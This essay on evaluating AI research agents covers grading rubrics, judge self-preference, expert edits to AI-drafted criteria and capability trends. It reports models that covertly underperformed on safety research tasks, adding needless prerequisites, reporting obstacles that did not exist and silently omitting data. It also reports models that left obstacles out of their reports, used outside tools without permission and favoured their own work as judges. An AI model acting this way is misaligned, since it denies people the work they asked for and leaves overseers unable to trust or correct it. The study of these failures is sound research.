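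Requiring a perfect score makes sense for integrity, because one fabricated result can make a paper worthless. It makes less sense for completeness and sufficiency, where it treats a missing log file or a single run of a deterministic baseline as equivalent to a failed experiment. For those two conditions, the 90% results and the average scores are better guides to how far an agent was from success.

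The benchmark also has no human score for comparison, because nobody had pursued these directions before and there were no human follow-ups to grade. Published papers often lack logs for every seed or a record of failed attempts, so many might fail the completeness condition. However, the agents knew these requirements in advance, and a human author of an ordinary paper would not. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that agents don't reliably satisfy a long list of stated requirements, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with scientists.

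### A judge that is also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own, and came first. It graded each one four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. Lee and colleagues chose it because it was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5. On a sample of 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times in 86.5% of cases, against 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But this consistency does not rule out bias, since a model could favour its own work every time.

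They also compared the grading with the opinions of the original scientists, who read anonymous follow-ups to their own papers. The automatic verdict on whether a follow-up had met its aim matched all 41 of the experts' judgments. The experts also named 133 major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge's assessment matched the expert's on 83% of those covered, so the grading captured about 78% of the weaknesses overall. It captured only about 48% of 73 comments on scientific quality and impact. The rubrics work well for the stated conditions but miss much of what makes a paper worth reading. One scientist, for example, complained that the papers "do not tell a story".

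This comparison can't show whether the judge favours itself, because the experts read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark by the company K-Dense shows how much such a preference could matter. It rates scientific work out of 10, with 8 as the level at which a specialist would accept the work after minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of nine models to reach that level, with an average of 8.04. It was also one of the three judges, and it rated its own runs 0.83 points higher than the other judges did. If the three judges count equally, the other two gave it an average of

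8.04 − 0.83/3 ≈ 7.76,

and without its own vote no model would have reached 8. GPT-5.6 Sol may simply be a generous judge of everyone, so its ratings of the other models matter too.

In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, self-preference can't explain the main result, because GPT-6 Astra rejected all of its own submissions too. But self-preference could explain part of the model's lead on integrity, where it had 11 passes and its nearest rivals had six and four. A fairer ranking would use judges from several developers and exclude each model's grades for its own work.

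### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, where colleagues already know what they would accept from each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics, planning research projects and running pilot experiments. Models have to gather context and use tools, and the rubrics contain the same requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

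In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that the items the models pass may be the easy ones, so this average doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, agents could generate promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

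One pilot experiment shows how an agent can treat its work as finished when its result comes from an error in the setup. GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If runs were cut off at random, such a limit would lower the measured score of a model that otherwise answers 80% of questions correctly to about 62%. A researcher who saw so many empty answers would normally suspect the setup, raise the limit and run the experiment again.

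Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round, in November, met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the task of analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor.

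In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which may help explain why they relied on first attempts. An agent that rates its first draft above a better human version is unlikely to write a second, and relaunching it to review its work won't help much if the review has the same bias.

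Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, which also sets the standard, so the scores may not apply to a chemistry laboratory or a software company. But a standard for employees' work has an advantage over a list of conditions written for a benchmark, because people already use it to accept or reject real work. The standard also changes as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

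### Obstacles left out of the final message

An agent sometimes has to stop because something blocks it, such as a missing file or a service it can't reach. If it mentions the obstacle, the researcher can supply the file or decide that the work is good enough without it. Otherwise, the researcher may mistake a partial result for a complete one.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Both tests were designed to reveal this problem, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. On most of the company's alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

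In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one writer's assessment, though he reports that most of the feedback he has seen is negative.

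OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently recognise and describe many of these obstacles when told to, so at least part of the problem is that they don't infer on their own that a report of finished work should include what went wrong.

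## AI-drafted criteria and expert correction

Specialists could save some of the work of writing down their standards by correcting a model's first draft. Their corrections are also some of the most direct evidence of how well models set criteria, because they show where the draft differed from what the specialists wanted.

### The 112 corrections

An AI agent, Claude Opus 5, drafted the instructions and rubrics for *Into the Unknown* from the scientists' conditions for success and two or three sentences about each research direction. The scientists then went through the drafts line by line and made 112 edits, 71 to the instructions and 41 to the rubrics. Because they had already stated their main conditions, the edits show how well a model fills in the details of a standard, not whether it could have chosen the standard.

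Lee and colleagues published every edit with a category. The table groups their categories into seven kinds.

| Kind of edit | Instructions | Rubrics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, definitions, notation and presentation | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Scientific facts and methods | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Measures and statistics | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Baselines, data and experimental protocol | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Scope and feasibility | 9 | 6 | 15 |
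| Integrity and record-keeping | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Thresholds for success | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Some edits were trivial. Two removed stray asterisks, and one clarified that "seeds" meant random seeds, not the seed lasers that plasma physicists use. Others supplied facts that an outsider could easily get wrong. In the project on radiation damage in metals, the scientist excluded every configuration of atoms in a folder called NotConverged, because their energies and forces were unreliable. In another project, Claude had assumed that a software package included two baseline methods, but the agent would have to write them itself.

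Several edits changed what would count as success. One project tests a theory of colour vision. People see the difference between two very different colours as smaller than the sum of the small steps between them, and the theory links this to the eye's three types of cone cell. The AI's draft compared a cone-based model with only one alternative. The scientist asked for five alternatives and required a comparison with the best of them. If all six models were equally good and only noise separated them, the cone model would beat a single rival half the time, but would beat all five only one time in six.

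Another edit reversed the order of the steps in a project. A chain of linked qubits on a quantum chip can imitate simple waves in a plasma, and an extra interaction between the qubits might let it imitate more complicated effects. The draft told the agent to choose an effect and then build a model that reproduces it. The scientist pointed out that it isn't clear which effects each possible interaction can describe, so the agent should choose an interaction first and then find out which effect it matches.

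Claude's drafts were too lenient in some places and too strict in others. For a new model of the forces between tantalum atoms, Claude based the main comparison on just one group of test configurations, which the original paper used in a figure. The scientist extended the comparison to all the groups. For a neural network that solves equations, Claude required the agent to extend the method to new boundary conditions and new families of equations, and to prove where it must fail. The scientist made all of this optional. Under all-or-nothing grading, work that the scientist was willing to accept would have failed for missing any of these requirements.

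The number of edits is a poor guide to the quality of the drafts. Sixteen corrections appear twice, once in the instructions and once in the rubric, and the decision about the quantum chip accounts for about 14 edits. The number per project ranges from 1 to 31, with a median of 6. A project with one edit may have had an excellent draft, or the scientist may have reviewed it in a hurry.

Nor can the count show which errors the scientists missed. They seem to have missed at least one. In a quantum-computing project, one edit limits the results table to a single way of counting a circuit's operations, while another keeps three counts that the first had ruled out. Two experts who edit the same draft separately could estimate how many errors remain. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of these are the same, the total is roughly

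N ≈ ab / c.

If one expert finds 20 errors in the draft and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is about 30, of which they have found 25. The true total is probably higher, because both experts will tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

The rubrics also had no item for eight of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists later found in the agents' papers. People who start from a draft may be slow to notice topics it leaves out. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 criteria, had people both write and review its rubrics to reduce this kind of anchoring.

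### When the model works alone

Models do much worse without a specialist's conditions to start from. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in areas such as chat, coding and science, and asked models to pick the answer people had preferred in each pair. Each model tried this without a rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with one people had written after seeing only the request.

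| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The models could apply good criteria fairly well but had trouble coming up with them. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Using more computing to generate extra rubrics didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many it generated, and guessing would score 50%. Giving it eight human criteria instead of two raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

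One request was for a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric required the answer to state that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and design patterns, so an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything scored higher than an honest one that covered less. A research agent makes a similar mistake when it writes a detailed checklist for an experiment that can't answer the research question.

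The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were hard to judge, often because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. They also used human preferences to define the right choice, which favours human criteria. The tasks were not research projects, and stronger models have come out since.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which GPT-4o, an older model, scored 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with naively generated ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models write better rubrics when they can see rubrics for similar questions, though the results still fall short of those written by humans.

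A newer method tests draft criteria on real answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and calculate for each criterion c

e(c) = pass rate of the stronger model − pass rate of the weaker model.

A model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one with the highest average e(c). It then adds missing criteria, partly by writing answers that satisfy the rubric and asking a reviewer what is still wrong with them. Finally, it deletes any criterion that has an e(c) below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy. The resulting rubrics agreed with expert rubrics 9% more closely than those from the best rival method. Tkachenko and colleagues work at Handshake AI, which developed the method.

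The calculation assumes that the stronger model gives better answers. In the database example, stronger models might promise a complete converter more often, while weaker ones might admit they can't write one. The criterion about admitting limits would then have a negative e(c). The method could delete this criterion, the most important in the rubric, and a specialist would still have to notice that it was missing.

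### Errors in expert-written criteria

Experts make mistakes too, and strong models can expose them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists each re-examined questions in their own subfield, across six benchmarks. In four of them, they reviewed the 250 questions on which the original grading had rejected every answer by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question or its reference answer was faulty in 143 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a physics error in the other 12.

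Some of the faults were simple. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. A question about the energy of a magnetic system left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. The person who wrote it probably took the convention for granted, as specialists often do with their own standards.

Such faults are overrepresented in the 250 cases, which include only questions that a strong model "failed". Suppose one question in ten has a wrong reference answer and a model solves 95% of the sound ones. Out of 100 questions, it would get four or five of the 90 sound ones wrong, and its correct answers to the ten faulty ones would also be marked wrong. About 69% of its apparent errors would then be due to wrong reference answers.

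For the other two benchmarks, the physicists audited questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 in CritPt, although experts had written both. Correcting CMT-Benchmark raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, its score rose from 32.3% to 87.5% on the questions that remained. Most of that rise came from different grading, since the model already scored 82.6% on the audited questions before any repairs. The official answers were unavailable, so the physicists derived their own. They could see the model's answers while judging a question, which may sometimes have swayed them.

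According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. In this case, experts had to do extra work to make the problems well defined. They could find the errors because each question was supposed to have one right answer that another physicist could derive. A wrong threshold in the rubric for an open research project is harder to catch, because two competent specialists may disagree about what the threshold should be.

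### How well models apply criteria

Once the criteria are settled, a model judge can apply them quickly. Evaluating the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each. The judge agreed perfectly with the scientists on whether follow-ups had met their aims, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because no submission met all of its scientist's conditions. A judge that rejected everything would also agree with any expert who did the same.

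The judge was less accurate in assessing individual weaknesses. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, and the judge passed the paper on both because it compared its method with many others, even though the comparisons didn't explain the motivation.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked individual numbers in the same benchmark. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were results and the rest were settings or extraction errors. The agents' files supported 158 of the results. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six appeared nowhere. One paper, for example, reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method.

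Searching the files for a number would therefore miss most of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file, and tests whether slightly different numbers would match just as well. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
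|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Program that also compares the context | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The program and the model work best together. In a subset not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correct. The program's failure to confirm a number is weak evidence against it, because most such numbers turned out to be supported. The human labels were also imperfect. When the first labeller relabelled 20 of the numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 75% of the new labels matched.

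Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions that GPT-6 Astra had judged. Claude passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30. Nobody determined which judge was right. Both found the fewest faults in the work of OpenAI's agents, so self-preference is unlikely to explain all of GPT-6 Astra's lead on integrity.

A judge can also miss errors because it checks too few of the numbers. The integrity rubrics contain only two or three items per submission on whether numbers match the records, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually passed them. But the program could confirm only 14% of the numbers in Claude's papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude may report its headline numbers correctly and the rest less carefully, though they haven't tested this.

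### A procedure for setting and checking criteria

These results suggest that models could do much of the drafting and checking while people keep control of the criteria. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies, so it doesn't show how well the steps would work together.

The experts fix the criteria before any results exist, as the most careful software projects did with their thresholds. Otherwise they may choose a threshold that the results happen to meet. To avoid anchoring on the model's draft, an expert can list the essential conditions before reading it. After the expert has corrected the draft, a second expert should try to apply it to an example, because the physics audit shows that authors can overlook many faults. This step probably takes the most expert time. Tkachenko and colleagues note that large datasets with expert rubrics can require hundreds of physicians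 or bankers. A single project needs only two people, who have to read closely.

To avoid repeating the "41/41" error, a separate checker then lists the required work from the approved plan, without using the agent's code. The checker can be a short script or another model, so the expert only has to confirm that the list is complete. A model from a different developer is preferable because it is less likely to overlook the same things as the agent.

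After the agent finishes, the checker reruns the code and traces each reported number to the run that produced it. The reviewers among the 936 agents found serious faults only by looking at the code, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labels show how often a real number ends up in the wrong place. Rerunning mostly takes computing time, but tracing can also take an expert's time. The 99 submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program finished checking contained an average of 147 numbers each, and the program can confirm about a quarter of such numbers. If an expert spent one minute on each of the rest, a paper would take nearly two hours. A model can sort the unconfirmed numbers so that the expert starts with the most doubtful. Agents could also avoid many of these errors by inserting numbers directly from the results files instead of retyping them.

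The harness should log every attempt automatically, so that the agent can't leave any out. Luo and colleagues' fault detector was much more accurate when it had such logs along with the code. Logging takes no expert time, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs of a few runs. Experts will have to read a sample and use a model to search the rest.

Changes to the criteria need approval, because agents sometimes reduce the scope of their work without asking, as Lee and colleagues found. Asking about every change would delay the work, but the experts can decide in advance which changes the agent only has to disclose. One of the 112 edits, for a plasma simulation, lets the agent add finer test points after seeing results, but not remove points to hide unfavourable results. Another allows changes to a neural network's design if the agent discloses them,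 tests their effect separately and gives the compared methods equal computing budgets. The expert then only has to rule on other changes, such as lowering a threshold or omitting an experiment. Someone must still be available to answer, or an agent working overnight will have to wait until morning.

### What scientists want to control

Scientists seem willing to hand over a good deal of work if they can check it. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many welcomed help with large datasets, code, documentation and administration. They wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened. Several already checked AI answers against the original publications.

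The interviews also suggest that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how they work and how to evaluate them. Ai2 proposes a benchmark in which scientists would help define the research practices to test. Ai2 found the interviewees through a network from its earlier surveys, so they may be more interested in AI than most scientists. Seventeen interviewees are enough to identify concerns but not to measure how common those concerns are.

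A rubric for the final paper would miss some of the interviewees' concerns, such as privacy and who is accountable for a finding. Some interviewees also worried about their own skills. One early-career biologist limits AI use while learning techniques they hope to teach. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the researcher learned nothing from producing it. Expert correction depends on those skills, because a scientist who has never worked with unconverged calculations may not know to exclude them.

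## Why agents miss a field's criteria, and how fast that is changing

Experts can correct an agent's criteria one project at a time. Whether they will still need to in a few years depends on why agents get the criteria wrong. Four explanations seem plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Missing information: nobody wrote the criteria down | Agents do well once somebody states the criteria in full |
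| Training: the model knows the criteria, but its training rewarded reaching targets that a program can check | Agents can describe criteria they don't meet, and do best where something enforces them |
| Harness: the software around the model handles time and memory badly | The same model does much better in another harness |
| Unwillingness: the model holds back on work it has doubts about | Quality depends on the subject of the work, even when the difficulty is the same |

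Several of these explanations can be true at once. An agent that skips a control experiment may not know that the field requires one, may have lost its notes in a restart, or may be deliberately withholding effort. The finished paper looks much the same in each case, so researchers have to read the logs or change one condition at a time to find the cause.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built a set of paper-replication tasks called Replica. They observe that repeating a study typically exposes details that the original paper underspecified. Filling in those details takes the same kind of exploration as open-ended research.

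Suppose a methods section leaves ten choices open, with two reasonable options for each, such as whether to remove outliers before or after averaging. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to run the study. An agent that guesses each choice correctly 80% of the time will get all ten right only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Many of the choices may hardly affect the result, but the agent can't tell from the paper which ones matter.

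Missing information must therefore cause some failures. But agents also miss criteria they were given. None of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* met all the conditions in their instructions, although strict grading makes that result look worse than it is.

A single project with a newer model is easier to interpret. In the newsletter One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research, preregister its hypothesis and methods, and write the paper. Preregistering has a standard meaning, which is to file a dated plan with an outside registry before seeing the results, so that readers can tell which analyses the researchers chose in advance. Although the request named this requirement, Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

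Some requests name a criterion without defining it. Mollick also asked for a fun and engaging website based on a famously punishing literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of material and tests. The next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not noticed the problems itself. Mollick finds it hard to tell whether such misses come from a difference in taste, a poor specification or a weakness in the AI. The quick fixes suggest that the model could do the work but had misjudged what Mollick meant by "fun". That is closer to missing information than the preregistration case is.

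### Knowing a criterion without acting on it

Agents often recognise the faults in their own work. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as fishing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that both agents finished with hours left, although their papers had not met the agents' own bar for success.

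This fits the training explanation, but an agent can also recognise a fault without knowing how to repair it, just as a reviewer can see that a measure is circular and have no better one to suggest. The evidence is clearer when the repair is easy. Disclosing a rerun takes one sentence, and writing a plan before the results takes no more effort than writing it afterwards, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain why an agent fails to do either.

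If the training explanation is right, models should also improve fastest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools, but warns that it has too little early data to detect a change reliably. Automatic checks also make a subject easier to measure as well as easier to train on, so some of the apparent lack of acceleration in other subjects may be due to a lack of measurement.

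A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for passing programmed checks and the other for work that specialists accept, and then give both an open question. In related work, Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent, on replication tasks, using rewards from a model judge that grades against automatically generated rubrics. They report that the judge has low noise and agrees with human assessments. Even so, an agent trained this way learns to satisfy a rubric it did not write, and with enough practice it may find the judge's errors, as the agents at Arcadia Impact did.

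Training a model to be more persistent may make it more likely to overstep its limits. A definition of done covers the means allowed as well as the work required, and a model can get better at finishing the work while getting worse at keeping to those means. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model left tasks unfinished less often than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits users had set, sometimes turning to outside tools without permission. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release and has not yet established the cause.

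### The same failures in another harness

The harness contributes to some failures. A bug repeatedly restarted the agents in the shadow evaluations, and OpenAI reduced the number of unreported obstacles just by adding instructions to Codex. But if the harness were the main cause, switching to a different one should remove most of the failures.

When Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw nearly every failure again. The faults were therefore not peculiar to OpenClaw. The rerun can't show how much a good harness would help, because the model changed at the same time. If a result is the sum of a model effect and a harness effect, then

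score(Opus, OpenClaw) − score(Sol, Codex) = (Opus − Sol) + (OpenClaw − Codex),

and a small difference could mean that both effects are small or that they cancel. Separating them would take all four combinations, with several runs of each.

A harness should be able to fix poor use of time and money more easily than any other failure. But the agents in the main runs underspent even though they could check their spending at any time and their instructions encouraged them to use the whole budget, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran out early. A better display of the remaining budget might not have helped in either case, because the hard part was knowing what the budget was for.

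### Unwillingness to do the work

An agent may also understand a goal but withhold effort. OpenAI found such a case in GPT-6 Astra and published it on 4 November 2026. In August, OpenAI researchers had complained that the model added needless prerequisites to safety research, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project on measuring sabotage by models was stuck for days until the team switched to a different model.

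To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the two versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden rubric items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially equally well on both.

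The company then removed groups of runs to see what remained of the difference.

| Runs included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expresses even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Doubt is therefore closely associated with the drop, even when the model's output contains no explicit decision to do less. But doubt may not cause the drop. If it tends to appear in runs that are already going badly, removing those runs would also narrow the gap. In a separate result, an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which suggests that caution contributes to the drop.

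Some of the work, such as training another model to evade monitoring, might make a cautious model hesitate. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. OpenAI found nothing in the model's reasoning to suggest a strategy of hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research, though it can't rule out motives that the reasoning doesn't show. Neel Nanda, also quoted there, objects that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

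A clearer rubric can help an agent that misjudges a goal, because that agent believes its work is good enough or aims at the wrong thing. An agent that holds back may understand the rubric perfectly, so a clearer one won't help. Its report is also misleading in a different way, because it hides what the agent chose not to do. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. A researcher who doesn't know that an agent held back may conclude that a method doesn't work when nobody has properly tried it.

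Even in this test, unwillingness explains only a small part of the missing work. Astra left about 84% of the items undone in the capabilities version and 90% in the safety version. If holding back explains the whole gap, it accounts for 6 of the 90 points of missing work in the safety version. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the model sometimes expresses doubts about capabilities research too. In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These are minimum figures, because the experiment suggests that Astra often holds back without stating it in its reasoning. But ethical doubt is unlikely to be why agents skip experiments in plasma physics or give up on a detector for tables of data.

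This unwillingness may come from training. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during Astra's reinforcement learning, and in certain tests one of the graders used there favoured quietly doing less over either openly refusing or fully completing the task. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader was responsible. Training is still the most likely main reason why agents neglect criteria that they know and could meet, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

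### Progress when someone else sets the goal

Models are quickly getting better at achieving goals that people give them. The clearest record comes from METR, which estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

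OpenAI has measured agents' success on its own research tasks, which are less tidy. In each case, a researcher had already decided what the agent should do.

| Work given to agents | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% completed (March 2026) | 46% completed (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% completed (March 2026) | 35% completed (October 2026) |

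OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a finished model. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI still sees weaknesses in research judgment and experiment planning, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

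The length of task that agents can handle depends heavily on how reliable they must be. In the essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times higher. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests.

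OpenAI's October figures give a similar answer if the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever a task doubles in length. The midpoints of the two ranges, on a scale of doublings, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The odds fall from 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54, a factor of 1.58. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the number of halvings needed from 2.8 hours is

log(4 / 0.85) / log(1.58) ≈ 3.4,

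which gives a task of about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, since this calculation uses only two points and makes no allowance for bad requests. By the same method, agents succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.2 hours. They need a task one-eighth as long to succeed four times in five, so length is a rather weak guide to whether an agent will finish a piece of real work. Part of the difficulty must come from something else, and one candidate is that real requests leave more for the agent to infer.

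Better execution doesn't always bring better reporting. According to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it leaves obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The trend can also be uneven. In Epoch AI's test of its own work, Claude Fable's average rose sharply between October and November, while Astra's did not.

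### Progress at choosing the goal

There is far less evidence on whether models are getting better at choosing goals. One of METR's new tasks comes close to testing this. It asks models to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, which requires deciding what to measure, what to compare and what counts as success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models' judgment may be improving despite these results.

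A count of zero is also a poor measure of progress. If a share q of a model's designs are useful, the chance that a batch of n contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the staff read 20 designs from each model, they would find nothing useful 82% of the time when q is 1%, and 36% of the time when q is 5%. A model could therefore produce useful evaluation designs five times as often and still score zero. Ratings of how close each design came would show gains much sooner.

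TasteVal shows a clearer trend, with the efficiency of the leading models doubling about every three months since December 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra now ranks first, above the trend, but that its score may involve some leakage. He adds that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with the test, and he suspects it may measure experimental design more than research taste. The test also gives models the goal, so it doesn't measure whether they can set the right one themselves.

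METR's speedrun experiment gives some evidence of how original agents are when the goal is fixed. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. The maintainer praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. These results are little evidence of whether the agents would have thought training speed worth pursuing.

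Mollick's project is more encouraging because Fable 5.2 chose the question, which was what happens when a government changes the fee for registering a company. Registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Several later records of business activity didn't change by a similar amount, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick considers the topic important and the design clever, and on first reading judged the paper better than what second-year doctoral students would produce.

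The agent was worse at deciding what the paper needed. It added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. The agents in the shadow evaluations had mostly answered criticism with caveats, so Fable's extra analyses may be an improvement, but neither approach separates the criticisms that matter from those that don't. Nobody has fully checked the results. One professor's view of one paper can't establish a trend, and neither can Anthropic's TASTE result, which is a single measurement. To measure progress, someone would have to give successive models the same open questions and have specialists grade the aims before any experiments began. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with newer models, which would provide part of that evidence.

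### What the forecasts assume about judgment

Forecasts of how soon AI will transform AI research depend partly on this missing evidence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that progress on checkable tasks alone will make AI systems more efficient but won't produce explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor k and leave the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

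S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

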